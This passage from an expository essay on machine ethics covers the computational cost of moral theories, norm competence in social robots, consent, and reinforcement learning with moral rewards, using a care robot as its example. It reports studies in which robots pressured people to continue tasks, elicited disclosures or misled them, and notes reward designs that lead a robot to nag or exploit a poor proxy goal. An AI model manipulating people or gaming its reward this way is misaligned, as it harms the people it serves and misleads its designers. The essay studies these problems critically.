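Looking after several people creates a further difficulty. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where unwatched children may get into mischief. A care-home robot with twelve residents would face the same problem, since one resident's condition can change while the robot is visiting another. Mathematicians call the general version the restless bandit problem. Even determining whether the best possible reward is above zero is PSPACE-hard, which rules out an efficient method that always comes within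 a fixed percentage of the best result.

Predicting how people will respond to one another requires still more computation. The woman's behaviour may depend on what she thinks her daughter expects the robot to say. If the robot considers four models of the other person at each of four levels of such reasoning, it has to solve 4⁴ = 256 planning problems with hidden information. Stenseke cites a study that fitted a model to data from many games and found that players reasoned an average of about 1.5 levels deep. In other studies he cites, computer players gained little from going beyond two levels. A robot could probably stop early too, at least in situations like those games.

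### Are rules cheaper?

In *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2020), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel gave formal support to the common view that rules need less computation. They asked how hard it is to determine whether a moral principle permits a given plan. Under act-deontology, which judges the actions themselves, this takes linear time because a program can check each action once. Under utilitarianism, the problem is PSPACE-complete because whether a plan is acceptable depends on how it compares with the other available plans.

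Checking whether a plan satisfies a principle based on avoiding harm is a co-NP-complete problem. A computer can quickly verify a single counterexample that shows the plan is impermissible, but confirming that no counterexample exists may take an exponential search. On this analysis, "do no harm" is much harder to apply than a list of forbidden acts.

These results favour deontology less than they seem to. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's linear check applies to an existing plan, and finding a plan is often PSPACE-complete even without any moral principle. If a robot has to get the woman safely through the day without lying to her, it can easily check a plan for lies, but it still has to find a plan that keeps her safe. The check also relies on labels for actions that are wrong in themselves. "Tell the daughter" could not have a permanent label, because whether it is wrong depends partly on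 whether the woman has agreed.

*Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) reports that an earlier analysis by Reynolds (2005) reached a different result, finding that consequentialism and deontology both need exponential time in the worst case. It treats the conflict as a sign that researchers understand the subject poorly. The results may differ because the two analyses examined different problems under the same names. Stenseke later concluded that there is no straightforward answer to whether deontology generally needs less computation, and that in many cases it does not.

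A small change to the golden rule, the principle of treating others as you would like them to treat you, can affect how much computation it requires. On the simplest reading, an agent checks each of n actions against its own p preferences, which takes n × p comparisons. This works badly when people's preferences differ. As Stenseke points out, a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the agent checks the preferences of o other people instead, the number of comparisons rises to n × p × o. With 10 actions, 20 preferences per person and 3 other people, the total rises from 200 to 600, a negligible increase for a computer. But the robot now needs to know 60 preferences that belong to other people, including some they may never have mentioned.

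Rules that must work well when everybody follows them can be even harder to find. Stenseke compares the search for such rules with the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody benefits from changing only their own. Finding an equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard, and so is getting close to it. If people can follow a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights, finding a stable arrangement becomes easier, but finding the best one usually remains NP-hard.

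### The cost of a richer logic

A robot that reasons about its rules needs a language to express them in, and reasoning in a more expressive language generally takes more computation. Even in propositional logic, which only combines whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not", checking whether a set of statements can all be true is NP-complete. Logics that add necessity, knowledge or obligation usually represent these ideas with possible worlds. In most of the standard ones, checking whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete.

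Representing what several people know can require still more computation. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The distinction matters in a household, where a daughter may know that her mother skips tablets without her mother knowing that she knows. Adding an operator for common knowledge makes the validity problem EXPTIME-complete. Such problems provably need exponential time in the worst case, whether or not P equals NP. Stenseke also cites a proof of undecidability for a fragment of one logic of agency, which expresses who brings something about.

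Designers can reduce the computation a robot's reasoning requires by limiting what its logic can express. Governatori and colleagues produced a tractable logic for rules with exceptions in 2013, but it can only apply obligations and permissions to simple statements and their negations. It can represent a duty to remain silent unless there is an emergency, but it can't directly express a general rule about everything that any user might confide. A robot with only a dozen rules, though, may never need much time, even in a logic that demands more computation. For example, the conflict between the mother's request and her daughter's order takes four lines to prove by hand.

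### A timing experiment

Stenseke and Balkenius tested how much time a robot can save by turning calculations into rules. They created simulated environments with ten situations, each offering a set of possible actions. Every action had a consequence worth a random whole number between −40 and +40. The programs did not know these values in advance and had to discover them by trying the actions. The researchers counted the steps that three programs took over 300 rounds of decisions:

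- ConsExplore tried every action in a situation, compared all the results and then chose the best.
- ConsExploit repeated the first action it found with a positive value, without looking for a better one.
- ConsExploreDeo explored in the same way as ConsExplore, but then saved the best action as a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y".

ConsExplore, ConsExploit and ConsExploreDeo all approached their best average results after roughly 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore, but its results were only satisfactory. ConsExploreDeo reached the same optimal values as ConsExplore with one twentieth of the resources.

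The result is useful but unsurprising, because ConsExplore compared the same known values every time a situation recurred. The amount of computation saved depends on how often situations recur, and a rule that a robot uses only once saves none. The simulated situations also recurred in exactly the same form, so the programs avoided the difficulty of recognizing when a rule applies.

The programs also learned by trying actions. ConsExplore had to perform an action worth −40 to find out that it was bad, and Stenseke and Balkenius acknowledge that this strategy suits situations in which no action is devastating. It doesn't suit a care robot that would have to reveal the woman's secret to learn how much this would upset her.

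### Paying for the answer beforehand

A stored rule is quick to use because somebody has already worked out the right answer. If a robot describes its situation with 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user is alone and whether she has eaten, there are over a billion possible situations. An ethicist writing down one verdict a second, around the clock, would take about 34 years to cover them all. One general rule can cover millions of situations, but its author has to know that it gives an acceptable answer in all of them.

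Stenseke warns against "optimistic conservatism", the assumption that an established rule must have good reasons behind it. People may keep a convention because everyone expects everyone else to keep it, even when another would be better for all. Similarly, a rule to call relatives after every refusal might remain in a robot's software for years because nobody had tested an alternative, and it would still run very fast.

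Virtue ethics has no explicit procedure for Stenseke to time, so he examines its emphasis on learning from experience. One standard result gives a number of labelled examples that is enough for a machine to learn a rule:

m = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ).

Here |H| is the number of rules the machine chooses among, ε is the highest error rate its designers will accept, and δ is the highest chance they will accept of exceeding that rate. The formula assumes that one of these rules is correct and that the examples resemble the cases the machine will meet later.

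For a robot that observes 20 yes-or-no facts, with ε and δ both set at 5%, the formula gives about 14.5 million examples if any rule might be correct. There are only about a million different situations, so this is little better than telling the robot the answer to each one. If its designers assume that the correct rule is a single list of conditions, such as "tell the nurse if the dose is missed and the user is confused", about 500 examples are enough. But this assumption may be false. If the right time to tell the nurse depends on several alternative sets of conditions, the robot can't learn the correct rule from any number of examples, because none of the rules it can choose from has that form.

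A well-trained robot may act as quickly as an experienced nurse because most of the computation was done earlier, during training. Its speed doesn't mean that the moral problem was easy.

### Does intractable mean unworkable?

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" if the usual beliefs about the limits of fast computation are correct. The conclusion is reasonable for machines that must find the best answer to every problem of these kinds. It doesn't rule out imperfect moral machines, and Stenseke doesn't claim that it does. He recommends that developers aim for the best result possible with limited resources.

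However, the problems may be small. With four sensible actions, the care robot has only 64 ordered plans, and it could check them all before the woman finished her sentence. Designers can keep the list short by deciding beforehand which actions a robot should consider. This works well for many everyday decisions, but it shifts some of the moral judgement to whoever writes the list.

Even a large problem may be far from the worst case. The manager's problem of filling a nurse's shift is NP-hard in general, but real visits last a whole number of minutes, and an eight-hour shift has only 480. A program can go through the visits one by one and record which total times it can reach. For 60 visits, this takes about 29,000 simple steps, while checking every combination would take about a billion billion. The problem becomes hard again only when the numbers have many digits. Stenseke notes that many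 other NP-hard problems also become hard only as one part of the input grows, so a designer needs to know which part that is and how large it will be.

Approximation may also be good enough. If the robot picks 459 plans at random from the 6.6 billion billion available with 20 actions, there is a 99% chance that at least one is in the best 1%, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The number would be the same if there were a thousand times as many plans. Random search therefore avoids the combinatorial explosion if the robot can evaluate each plan it picks and a plan in the best 1% is acceptable.

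In an ordinary case, 459 random attempts are probably enough, because many ways of handling a refusal are about equally good. In an emergency, perhaps only one plan in a billion would save the woman's life, and the same number of attempts would almost certainly miss it. Stenseke makes the related point that somebody has to justify how far from the best answer a machine may be. He is right that this is a moral question, and it is a familiar one, since hospitals and airlines already decide how much risk to accept without knowing how to eliminate it.

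People have limited time and memory too. If they can behave decently without solving intractable problems, a machine might do the same. Stenseke develops this idea in his Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that human moral thinking is subject to such limits. He adds that a theory meant to guide action should require only what its followers can compute. The comparison with people is a strong reply to anyone who rejects robots simply because they can't optimize, but it doesn't show that a particular robot is good enough, because a nurse starts with decades of experience and the robot may not. A fair test would compare the robot with a competent carer who had the same few seconds to respond.

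A consequentialist can also reply that good results are the criterion of rightness, but that agents should use some simpler procedure to make decisions. Stenseke allows that consequentialism may be better suited to the role of an ideal, but wonders what a moral theory is for if it can't inform decisions. A designer can still use the theory to choose between procedures. The designer can see that one set of rules led to fewer injuries and broken confidences than another without knowing the best plan in each of a thousand past refusals.

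### The argument from the halting problem

A more sweeping argument starts from Alan Turing's result about the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no single program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses this result against explicit ethical machines that infer their moral principles from data. The argument has four main steps:

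1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in all circumstances, and within the time available.
2. An artificial agent reaches its decisions by running a program.
3. Because of the halting problem, no separate checking machine can guarantee that the program will always reach a decision.
4. These machines therefore cannot count as moral agents.

In Passamonti's example, a military drone has decided to strike an airbase, but civilians then gather near the target. The drone begins to reconsider, checking whether a strike is consistent with its commitments to destroy military targets, limit collateral damage and respect international law. If the calculation never ends, the drone carries out the strike without having decided to do so in light of the new information.

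The example identifies a real design fault, but Turing's theorem does not support the general conclusion. The theorem shows that no single method can determine whether every program stops, but engineers can often show that a particular program does. A program that scores 30 actions and picks the highest will stop if each score takes a limited number of steps. Passamonti argues that because people can't interpret what a machine has learned, they can't know whether it will finish. This does not follow, because a neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, even if nobody understands why it gives the answer it does.

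A time limit deals with the remaining cases. Anyone can determine whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Passamonti himself requires a moral agent to decide within the time available, so the halting problem does not arise. Engineers could program the drone to abort the strike unless it confirms the strike within two seconds. Passamonti doesn't consider this possibility. The people who set the timer have made a moral decision that makes the civilians safer, though he might reply that a drone that aborts because time ran out has not made one itself.

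Passamonti also assumes that a human operator would always decide, even if only to continue the current action. People sometimes freeze, and nobody can prove that a given officer won't. If moral agency required such a proof, humans might not be moral agents.

Turing's work limits how robots can be tested. A related result, Rice's theorem, implies that no program can correctly determine, for every piece of software, whether it has a particular kind of behaviour, such as never revealing a secret. A regulator therefore can't have a universal testing program for moral behaviour. It could still require manufacturers to use software simple enough to verify, like the small consequence engine that researchers proved followed its priorities.

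A deadline guarantees that the robot will do something, but designers must still choose the default. Aborting is clearly the safer default for the drone, but the care robot has no equally obvious one. If the daughter calls before the robot has finished weighing her mother's request, staying silent may leave a medical problem untreated, and reporting may break a confidence.

### Moral breadth and depth

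*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) proposes that different moral theories exist partly because computation is limited. It distinguishes moral breadth, how many people and relationships an agent considers separately, from moral depth, how many steps ahead the agent follows the consequences. With a fixed amount of computation, an agent can increase one only by reducing the other.

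Kanwal and colleagues measure breadth b by adding the number of people or groups to the number of relationships between them. Depth H is the number of future steps. In their simplified model, an agent with computing budget B has to satisfy

αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. Suppose α, β and p are all 1, the budget is 100, and everyone in a household has a relationship with everyone else. With three people, b is 3 + 3 = 6 and the robot can look 15 steps ahead. Adding a nurse raises b to 4 + 6 = 10 and reduces the depth to 9 steps. With a fifth person, b is 15 and the robot can look only 5 steps ahead.

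The paper's main example shows how either kind of limit can lead to a mistake. An online network contains two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links the groups. A moderator can punish the extremists alone or punish the connector as well.

| Steps considered | Value of punishing extremists only | Value of punishing connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
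| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead punishes the connector too, because the resulting resentment has not had its full effect by then. One who looks ten steps ahead leaves the connector alone, which is the better choice in the long run. But looking further ahead doesn't help a moderator who groups the connector with the extremists, because that moderator has to treat all three alike. A care robot could make the same mistake by treating "the family" as one person. It could not then tell a son about a missed tablet without also telling the daughter, whom the woman did not want to know.

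Kanwal and colleagues suggest that moral theories are strategies for allocating limited computation. A utilitarian considers many people in moderate depth, while a contractualist, who must be able to justify an action to each person it affects, considers a few people in great depth. Deontological rules reduce computation by excluding forbidden actions before the search begins. Virtue ethics requires hardly any calculation at the moment of action because it relies on earlier learning. They also infer that people with the same values may disagree because they divide their effort differently. This seems plausible in the medication case, where a doctor with hundreds of patients and a daughter with only her mother to consider could want the same things for the mother and still reach different conclusions.

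The central trade-off is sound but unsurprising. If considering more people and looking further ahead both take computation, an agent with a fixed amount of it can't do both without limit. The exact curve comes from the formula Kanwal and colleagues chose for computation, which leaves out the worst-case time needed to search through possible plans. That time rises to 210,000 years with 20 actions, so the formula may greatly overstate how much a robot can consider. They call their descriptions of the theories caricatures, and they offer no measurements showing that people who hold a theory reason as the model suggests.

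A deeper objection is that the model is less neutral between moral theories than it appears. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values, but they judge every strategy by how far its total welfare over time falls short of the highest possible total. By that standard, a deontologist who keeps the woman's secret at some cost to total welfare has made an error that more computing power could correct. Most deontologists would deny this because they think some actions are wrong even for an agent who can foresee every result.

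## What everyday social situations require of a robot

A robot with unlimited computing power would still have to work out what kind of situation it was in. The rescue robots in Bristol hardly faced this problem, because the researchers had programmed the hole into the simulation and nobody doubted that falling in was bad. In a home, a hospital ward or a classroom, people often don't state the morally important facts. When the woman with the blood pressure tablets says "not now", she may intend to take one after lunch, or she may have stopped taking them and not want to discuss it in front of her neighbour.

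The right action also depends on people's roles and relationships. A nurse who asks whether the woman has taken her tablet is doing her job, but a neighbour who asks the same question may be prying. A classroom robot that overhears a child crying about trouble at home may have good reason to tell the teacher but not the other pupils. Often several people want different things from the robot at once, as the woman and her daughter do. People, unlike the hole, also react to the robot. A patient may lower her voice or hide her tablets because it is there.

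### Five parts of moral competence

The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz start from what people expect of one another, not from a moral theory. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), they divided human moral competence into four components and asked how a robot might acquire each. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), they treated moral vocabulary as a separate component, bringing the total to five.

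| Element | What it involves | Example for a care robot |
|---|---|---|
| System of norms | Knowing what a community expects in each context | People don't usually discuss someone's medicines in front of guests |
| Moral vocabulary | Words for norms, for breaking them and for responding | Understanding "secret", "snooping" and "sorry" |
| Moral judgement | Noticing that someone has broken a norm and assessing their part in it | Distinguishing a visitor who glimpsed the tablets from one who searched the drawer |
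| Moral action | Choosing what to do, including when norms conflict | Deciding whether to repeat a reminder |
| Moral communication | Explaining, objecting, apologizing | Telling the daughter why it sent no report |

A designer can build some of these abilities without the others, and can make a robot more competent without first deciding whether it is a full moral agent. But the abilities do depend on one another. If someone reveals the woman's illness on purpose, people want to know the reasons, whereas if it slips out, they ask whether the person could have prevented it. A robot that has told the neighbour about the tablets therefore has to give the right kind of explanation. "I thought she was the nurse" excuses a mistake, while "I thought somebody should know" tries to justify a choice, and the woman might accept one explanation but not the other.

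Malle and Scheutz suggest that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if it seems to have norms and a moral vocabulary, and to be capable of at least one of judgement, action and communication. People would then see it as having some rights and obligations and as open to blame. Because these conditions concern how the robot appears, one that talked fluently about promises and apologized gracefully might meet them while having a poor grasp of which norms applied in a given situation.

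The account is a useful list of what a robot needs, and it covers much that the consequence engines and duty-based programs leave out. But it doesn't establish that a community's norms are good. On a ward where staff routinely talk about patients as if they weren't there, a robot that learned the local norms perfectly would do the same.

### How a context activates norms

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a particular context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people don't demand it of each other.

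This definition includes context, which seems to matter a great deal. When the team asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they mentioned applied to only one scene. The research was preliminary, and the figure probably overstates how much norms differ between scenes, because few people would think to mention norms that apply everywhere, such as not hitting anyone. Still, it suggests that a robot's list of rules would grow almost as fast as the number of places the robot might go.

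People think "be quiet" when they see a library, without searching through a list of norms. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) call this context-sensitive activation in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*. For a robot, the cues include the room, the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the robot's own role.

Nobody knows exactly how people do this, but Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe two ways a robot might. It could collect cues until one context became likely enough, then activate all the norms for that context. Alternatively, each cue could activate its own norms, and the right set would usually result because the cues tend to occur together. The two methods would make different mistakes when the woman has a visitor. A robot that classified the whole scene might mistake a nurse's visit for a social one and withhold information the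 nurse needed. A robot that responded to separate cues might prepare a reminder because it saw the tablets and prepare to keep quiet because it saw an unfamiliar face, and it would still have to choose between reminding her and keeping quiet.

Malle and colleagues think it implausible that a context is a long list of conditions that must all hold. A designer who wrote the context into each rule would need such a list. For example, the robot would give its reminder at nine unless there is a visitor, but would still give it if the visitor is a nurse. People more likely estimate the context from many cues together, since they recognize a nurse who has left her uniform at home. A rule that required a uniform would fail in that case.

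A single score doesn't solve the problem either. On a scale that Malle and colleagues propose, 0 means that an action is prohibited, 0.5 that it is optional and 1 that it is required. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the visitor is a nurse, in which case mentioning the missed tablet scores 0.9. If she is a neighbour, it scores 0.1. The average is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58,

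which makes mentioning the tablet look roughly optional, although it isn't optional in either case. The sensible thing is to find out who she is. Malle and colleagues describe a proposal that attaches a margin of uncertainty to each score, and a wide margin would at least warn the robot not to trust the average. They also keep the strength of a demand separate from how many people comply with it, because people sometimes go on demanding strongly what fewer and fewer of them do.

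Learning more norms in advance may not be enough. *Extended Norms* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2022) argues that norms can't exist only as representations inside the machine, because people and robots may have to negotiate what counts as a relevant context. The woman might tell the robot that it can say anything in front of Joan, who is practically her sister. Training data about neighbours could not have supplied that fact, and the woman could withdraw the permission after a quarrel.

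### The frame problem and the visitor

The frame problem is the problem of knowing which facts matter to a decision without checking them all. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for a narrower difficulty in logic. They had to specify for their programs both what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged, for instance that handing someone a glass of water doesn't alter the time of day. With 20 actions and 200 facts, this could take nearly 4,000 statements. Logicians now have workable solutions to the narrow version, most of which treat a fact as still true unless something has changed it.

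That assumption can mislead the care robot. Suppose the woman told it last week that it could talk to her about her tablets at any time. At nine o'clock she is having tea with a visitor. The visitor's arrival hasn't changed the prescription, the woman's blood pressure or what she said last week, so the robot announces that it is time for her blood pressure tablet. A tactful carer would realize that the woman hadn't been thinking of visitors when she gave permission.

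To avoid this mistake, the robot has to pick out the few facts that matter from the hundreds it can observe. The relevant facts include whether the visitor can hear, whether she already knows about the illness and whether she talks to the daughter. The colour of her clothes seems irrelevant, but a nurse's uniform would matter, so a designer can't just tell the robot to ignore clothes. If the robot checked every fact for relevance, it would be carrying out the search it was supposed to avoid.

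The woman might then say, "I've already had it." The robot's records show that she hasn't. She may have forgotten, or she may be politely ending an awkward conversation. If the robot corrects her, it embarrasses her in front of her guest. If it records the dose as taken, its records become false. If it counts her remark as a refusal and applies the daughter's order, it may report a decision that she never made. The robot should probably say nothing more until the visitor has left and then ask again, if the delay is medically safe. A person can easily see this, but doing so depends on recognizing that the remark was meant for the visitor as much as for the robot.

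Malle and colleagues warn that a robot which compared every possible action with every norm would soon face a "computational explosion". They suggest that it start with the short list of things it ought to do in its current context. If a planned action isn't on the list, the robot can ask for clarification. This reduces the search considerably, but only after the robot has identified the context correctly.

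Some philosophers take the frame problem to show that machines can make only trivial decisions. But people can't check everything either. They rely on habits and familiar patterns and think harder when something doesn't fit, and a robot with enough suitable experience might do the same. In 2019 Malle and colleagues considered artificial agents unable to recognize the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. That judgement now looks dated, since models that interpret images and text can often describe such a scene in detail. But they may still prioritize the wrong consideration, as the planners in Han and colleagues' household tests often did.

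### Do people want robots to follow human norms?

People may expect different things of robots than of humans, so a robot that copied an experienced carer perfectly might still not behave as they wanted. In 2015 Malle and his collaborators published two online experiments with a total of 316 participants. Participants considered a scenario in which four people would die unless an agent, either a human or a robot, took an action that would save them but kill someone else. Some participants said whether the sacrifice was permissible before they learned what the agent did, while others learned the decision first and said whether it was wrong. They then rated how much blame the agent deserved on a 100-point scale.

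| Judgement | Human agent | Robot agent |
|---|---|---|
| The sacrifice is permissible | 65% | 78% |
| It was wrong to make the sacrifice | 49% | 13% |
| It was wrong to do nothing | 15% | 30% |
| Average blame for the sacrifice | 53.8 | 40.6 |
| Average blame for doing nothing | 18.2 | 31.8 |

People were much more willing to let a robot than a human sacrifice one person for four. The human received 35.6 more points of blame for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing, while the robot received only 8.8 more. Fewer people thought it wrong for the robot to act than to stand by, yet on average people blamed it slightly more for acting. A manufacturer that asked customers only about wrongness or only about blame could easily misread what they wanted.

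People do not always want a robot to make the utilitarian choice. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the agent had to rescue somebody. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who were to blame for it, and a web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. The earlier participants may have objected mainly to a robot that did nothing, and may not have wanted it to count lives regardless of who was to blame.

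These were written stories about life and death, so they provide little direct evidence about tablets and secrets, and popular opinion doesn't settle what a robot ought to do. But the results undermine the assumption that a designer can find out how people behave toward one another and have a robot do the same. For many ordinary situations, a community may not yet have settled norms for robots to learn.

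### How a robot changes the people around it

Robots can also alter what people do. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, collect examples from earlier experiments. One robot used a script adapted to people's cultural backgrounds and got them to help it for nearly 30% longer. Another persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Others led people to pour orange juice over a plant or take a wrong turn during an evacuation. Such studies show that even a robot's polite suggestion can influence people, but many are brief and carefully staged, as Berzuk and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't show how someone would respond to a robot after living with it for a year.

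A robot may even affect what people think is right. The roboticists Ryan Jackson and Tom Williams examined how robots respond to unclear commands. In many designs, the conversation software asks the speaker to clarify an unclear command before any other software has checked whether the command is acceptable. Suppose the daughter says, "Tell Mum the tablet is a vitamin", and there are two tablets on the tray. If the robot asks, "The white one or the blue one?", it seems willing to lie, even if a later check would stop it from lying.

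In experiments published in 2019, a robot's clarifying questions about improper commands gave people a false impression of what it was willing to do and weakened their sense that a norm forbade the action in that context. The experiments don't show that the effect lasts or that anyone went on to behave worse. The result is still worrying because a helpful question caused the harm without the robot breaking any rule. Designers could reduce the risk by having the robot check every plausible meaning of a command before asking which one the speaker intended. If all of them were unacceptable, the robot would object instead of asking.

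People also judge one another by how they treat robots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has suggested that cruelty to a robot seems a vice, but kindness to one hardly seems a virtue. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) tested this with 146 American adults in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They wrote 40 short stories about people's behaviour towards robots, at ten levels from very bad to very good. Each participant read four stories from one level, rated the person's courage, justice, prudence and temperance, and then rated how permissible the action was.

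Wang and colleagues found no sign of Sparrow's asymmetry. They base this partly on the good fit of a cubic curve between the two sets of ratings, but this is weak support because every cubic curve is symmetrical about some point, which needn't be the neutral one. The average ratings are more convincing. On a scale from 1 to 10, with a midpoint of 5.5, the people in the worst stories averaged about 3.1 for virtue and those in the best stories about 7.9, almost equally far from the midpoint. For the second-worst and second-best stories, the averages were about 3.7 and 8.3, so praise was, if anything, slightly stronger than condemnation.

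Answers to the three questions about permissibility were not very consistent with one another. Their reliability was 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Ratings of the four virtues were practically a single rating of good or bad. Although the results concern the morality of people rather than robots, they still matter for robot design. If the woman snaps at a robot that has embarrassed her, her visitor may think less of her, even though the robot's bad timing caused the outburst.

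### Why asking the user doesn't settle everything

One way to deal with so much uncertainty is to ask the user what she wants, both when she accepts the robot's terms and whenever a new situation arises. Asking respects her far more than guessing does, but her agreement has moral weight only if she understands what she is agreeing to and is free to refuse.

Berzuk and colleagues examine both conditions, mainly from the standpoint of Canadian law. A contract requires a "meeting of the minds", meaning that the parties understand the essence of their agreement. Informed consent, the standard in medicine and research, also requires the person to understand the risks. Social robots make such understanding difficult because their appearance misleads people. A robot that closes its eyes seems to have stopped watching, but it may have another camera elsewhere. Even someone who knows this may relax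 when the eyes close, because people respond to faces and movement partly by instinct.

Robots can also make it harder for people to refuse. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues discuss, people did a series of dull tasks after hearing that they could stop at any time. Whenever they tried to stop, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they went on because they believed the robot couldn't respond to anything unexpected. They were making allowances for it as a machine, even though they felt the kind of social pressure a person might exert.

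The person who accepts a robot's terms may also not be the one who bears the risk. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a session of about 15 minutes between a NAO robot and an autistic boy, who showed fewer autistic behaviours than in his classroom and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. One short session is little evidence of lasting benefit, and the original researchers mentioned the danger of permanent attachment. In cases like this a parent would normally accept the terms, often on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, but the child might tell the robot secrets without realizing that adults could hear them. The daughter who sets up her mother's care robot is in a similar position to the parent, although her mother is an adult who can speak for herself.

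Berzuk and colleagues call social robots "fundamentally deceptive", which seems too strong. People enjoy puppets without being fooled by them, and patients can validly consent to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works. The woman needs to know what her robot records, who can find out, and that she can say no without losing its help, but she doesn't need to understand its software. Berzuk and colleagues similarly recommend being open about the mismatch between a robot's appearance and its abilities and, where possible, confining that mismatch to matters that have little bearing on the person's decision.

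Even clear consent doesn't cover every situation in the medication case. When the woman accepted the terms, she may not have pictured refusing a tablet in front of a guest. If the robot asks her in front of the guest whether it may tell her daughter about the missed dose, the guest learns that she missed it. If it asks every day, it may wear her down until she agrees. The robot's microphone also picks up what the guest says, although the guest hasn't consented to anything. The robot therefore has to judge when, where and how often to ask, which takes some of the social understanding that asking was meant to replace.

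### Narrow tasks and clear roles

A robot may not need to understand social life in general. In *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (Robohub, 2015), Malle argues that robots will have specific roles in limited settings, which greatly reduces the norms each must learn. An elder-care robot, for example, doesn't need to know how to behave in a kindergarten. As for whose norms a robot should learn, Malle points to children, who learn those of their own community.

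Malle and colleagues later gave a technical reason to expect this to work. A robot that clears tables in a cafeteria meets only a few contexts, so its designers can list reliable signs of each, and the robot can look for those signs instead of analysing the whole scene. It mainly has to recognize whether someone has finished eating, and if it gets this wrong, that person loses only the rest of a meal.

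Hospital wards are harder, but they have formal roles. Staff wear uniforms, a rota records who is on duty, and the hospital has a policy on who may learn about a patient's medicines. When someone asks a ward robot about a patient's medicine, it could check whether that person is on the patient's care team and decline to answer if not. It wouldn't have to infer much from tone of voice. It would still need help when a patient whispered something she wouldn't tell a nurse.

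The reply is weakest for private homes, where people have several roles at once. The daughter is a relative, an unpaid carer and perhaps the owner of the robot, and her mother can go from being a patient to being a hostess within minutes. Even a robot that only gives reminders may have to give them during a party, an argument or a funeral reception.

Designers can sometimes change the task so that it requires less understanding. A wristband that vibrated at nine o'clock would remind the woman without revealing anything to her visitor, and the robot wouldn't have to identify the visitor. This is probably better than an elaborate program for judging when to speak. But the wristband wouldn't help once the woman said aloud that she didn't want the tablet and that her daughter mustn't know. Removing the robot's microphone would prevent it from hearing such a request, but also from talking with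 her, which may be much of the reason for giving her a social robot.

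## Robots that learn moral judgement

A designer could let the robot learn when to speak instead of removing its microphone. It could learn from examples, corrections or human writing what experienced carers know but rarely put into words, so nobody would have to write a rule for every visitor and every kind of refusal. Learning reduces some of the difficulties of programming moral theories into robots. But people still have to decide what the training rewards, who may correct the robot and which principles it reads, and those decisions raise the same moral questions.

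### Moral value as reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually improves its policy, which determines what it does in each situation. Training aims to maximize the expected total reward

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. To teach such a program morality, designers usually add moral rewards to the ones for its task. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives the example of a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It might lose reward for knocking someone into the river and gain reward for rescuing someone who is drowning.

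Dargasz argues that this method commits the designer to consequentialism, because it represents moral facts only as numbers that the program trades against one another. The formula is indeed expected utility summed over time, and the size of a penalty again represents how bad it is to override the woman who refused her tablet.

Applying the penalty to an act itself, such as lying, whatever its results, still doesn't produce a duty in the deontologist's sense. Suppose each lie carries a penalty of 100 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot will lie now if this prevents it from telling two lies two steps later, because their discounted penalty is 2 × 0.81 × 100 = 162, which is more than 100. If the two lies are ten steps away, their discounted penalty is only about 70, and the robot tells the truth. Most deontologists would reject lying now to prevent the later lies, however soon those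 would come.

The reward can also miss what the designer cares about. If the robot earns 1 point when the woman swallows her tablet, it may learn to nag her. If it also loses 0.2 points for each reminder, it will keep reminding her as long as one more reminder raises the chance that she takes the tablet by over 20 percentage points. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) argues more generally that a single reward reduces many moral considerations to one number, which hides the trade-offs and encourages the program to exploit a poor substitute for the real goal.

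One remedy is to give each value its own reward. A policy then has several scores, and it dominates another if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Suppose policy A scores 8 for health and 3 for privacy, B scores 5 and 9, and C scores 4 and 8. B dominates C, so the designer can discard C, but neither A nor B dominates the other. Separate scores show the conflict between the woman's health and her privacy, which a single total would hide. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that the method does not determine which of the remaining policies to use, so somebody still has to choose.

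### Learning which reasons outweigh which

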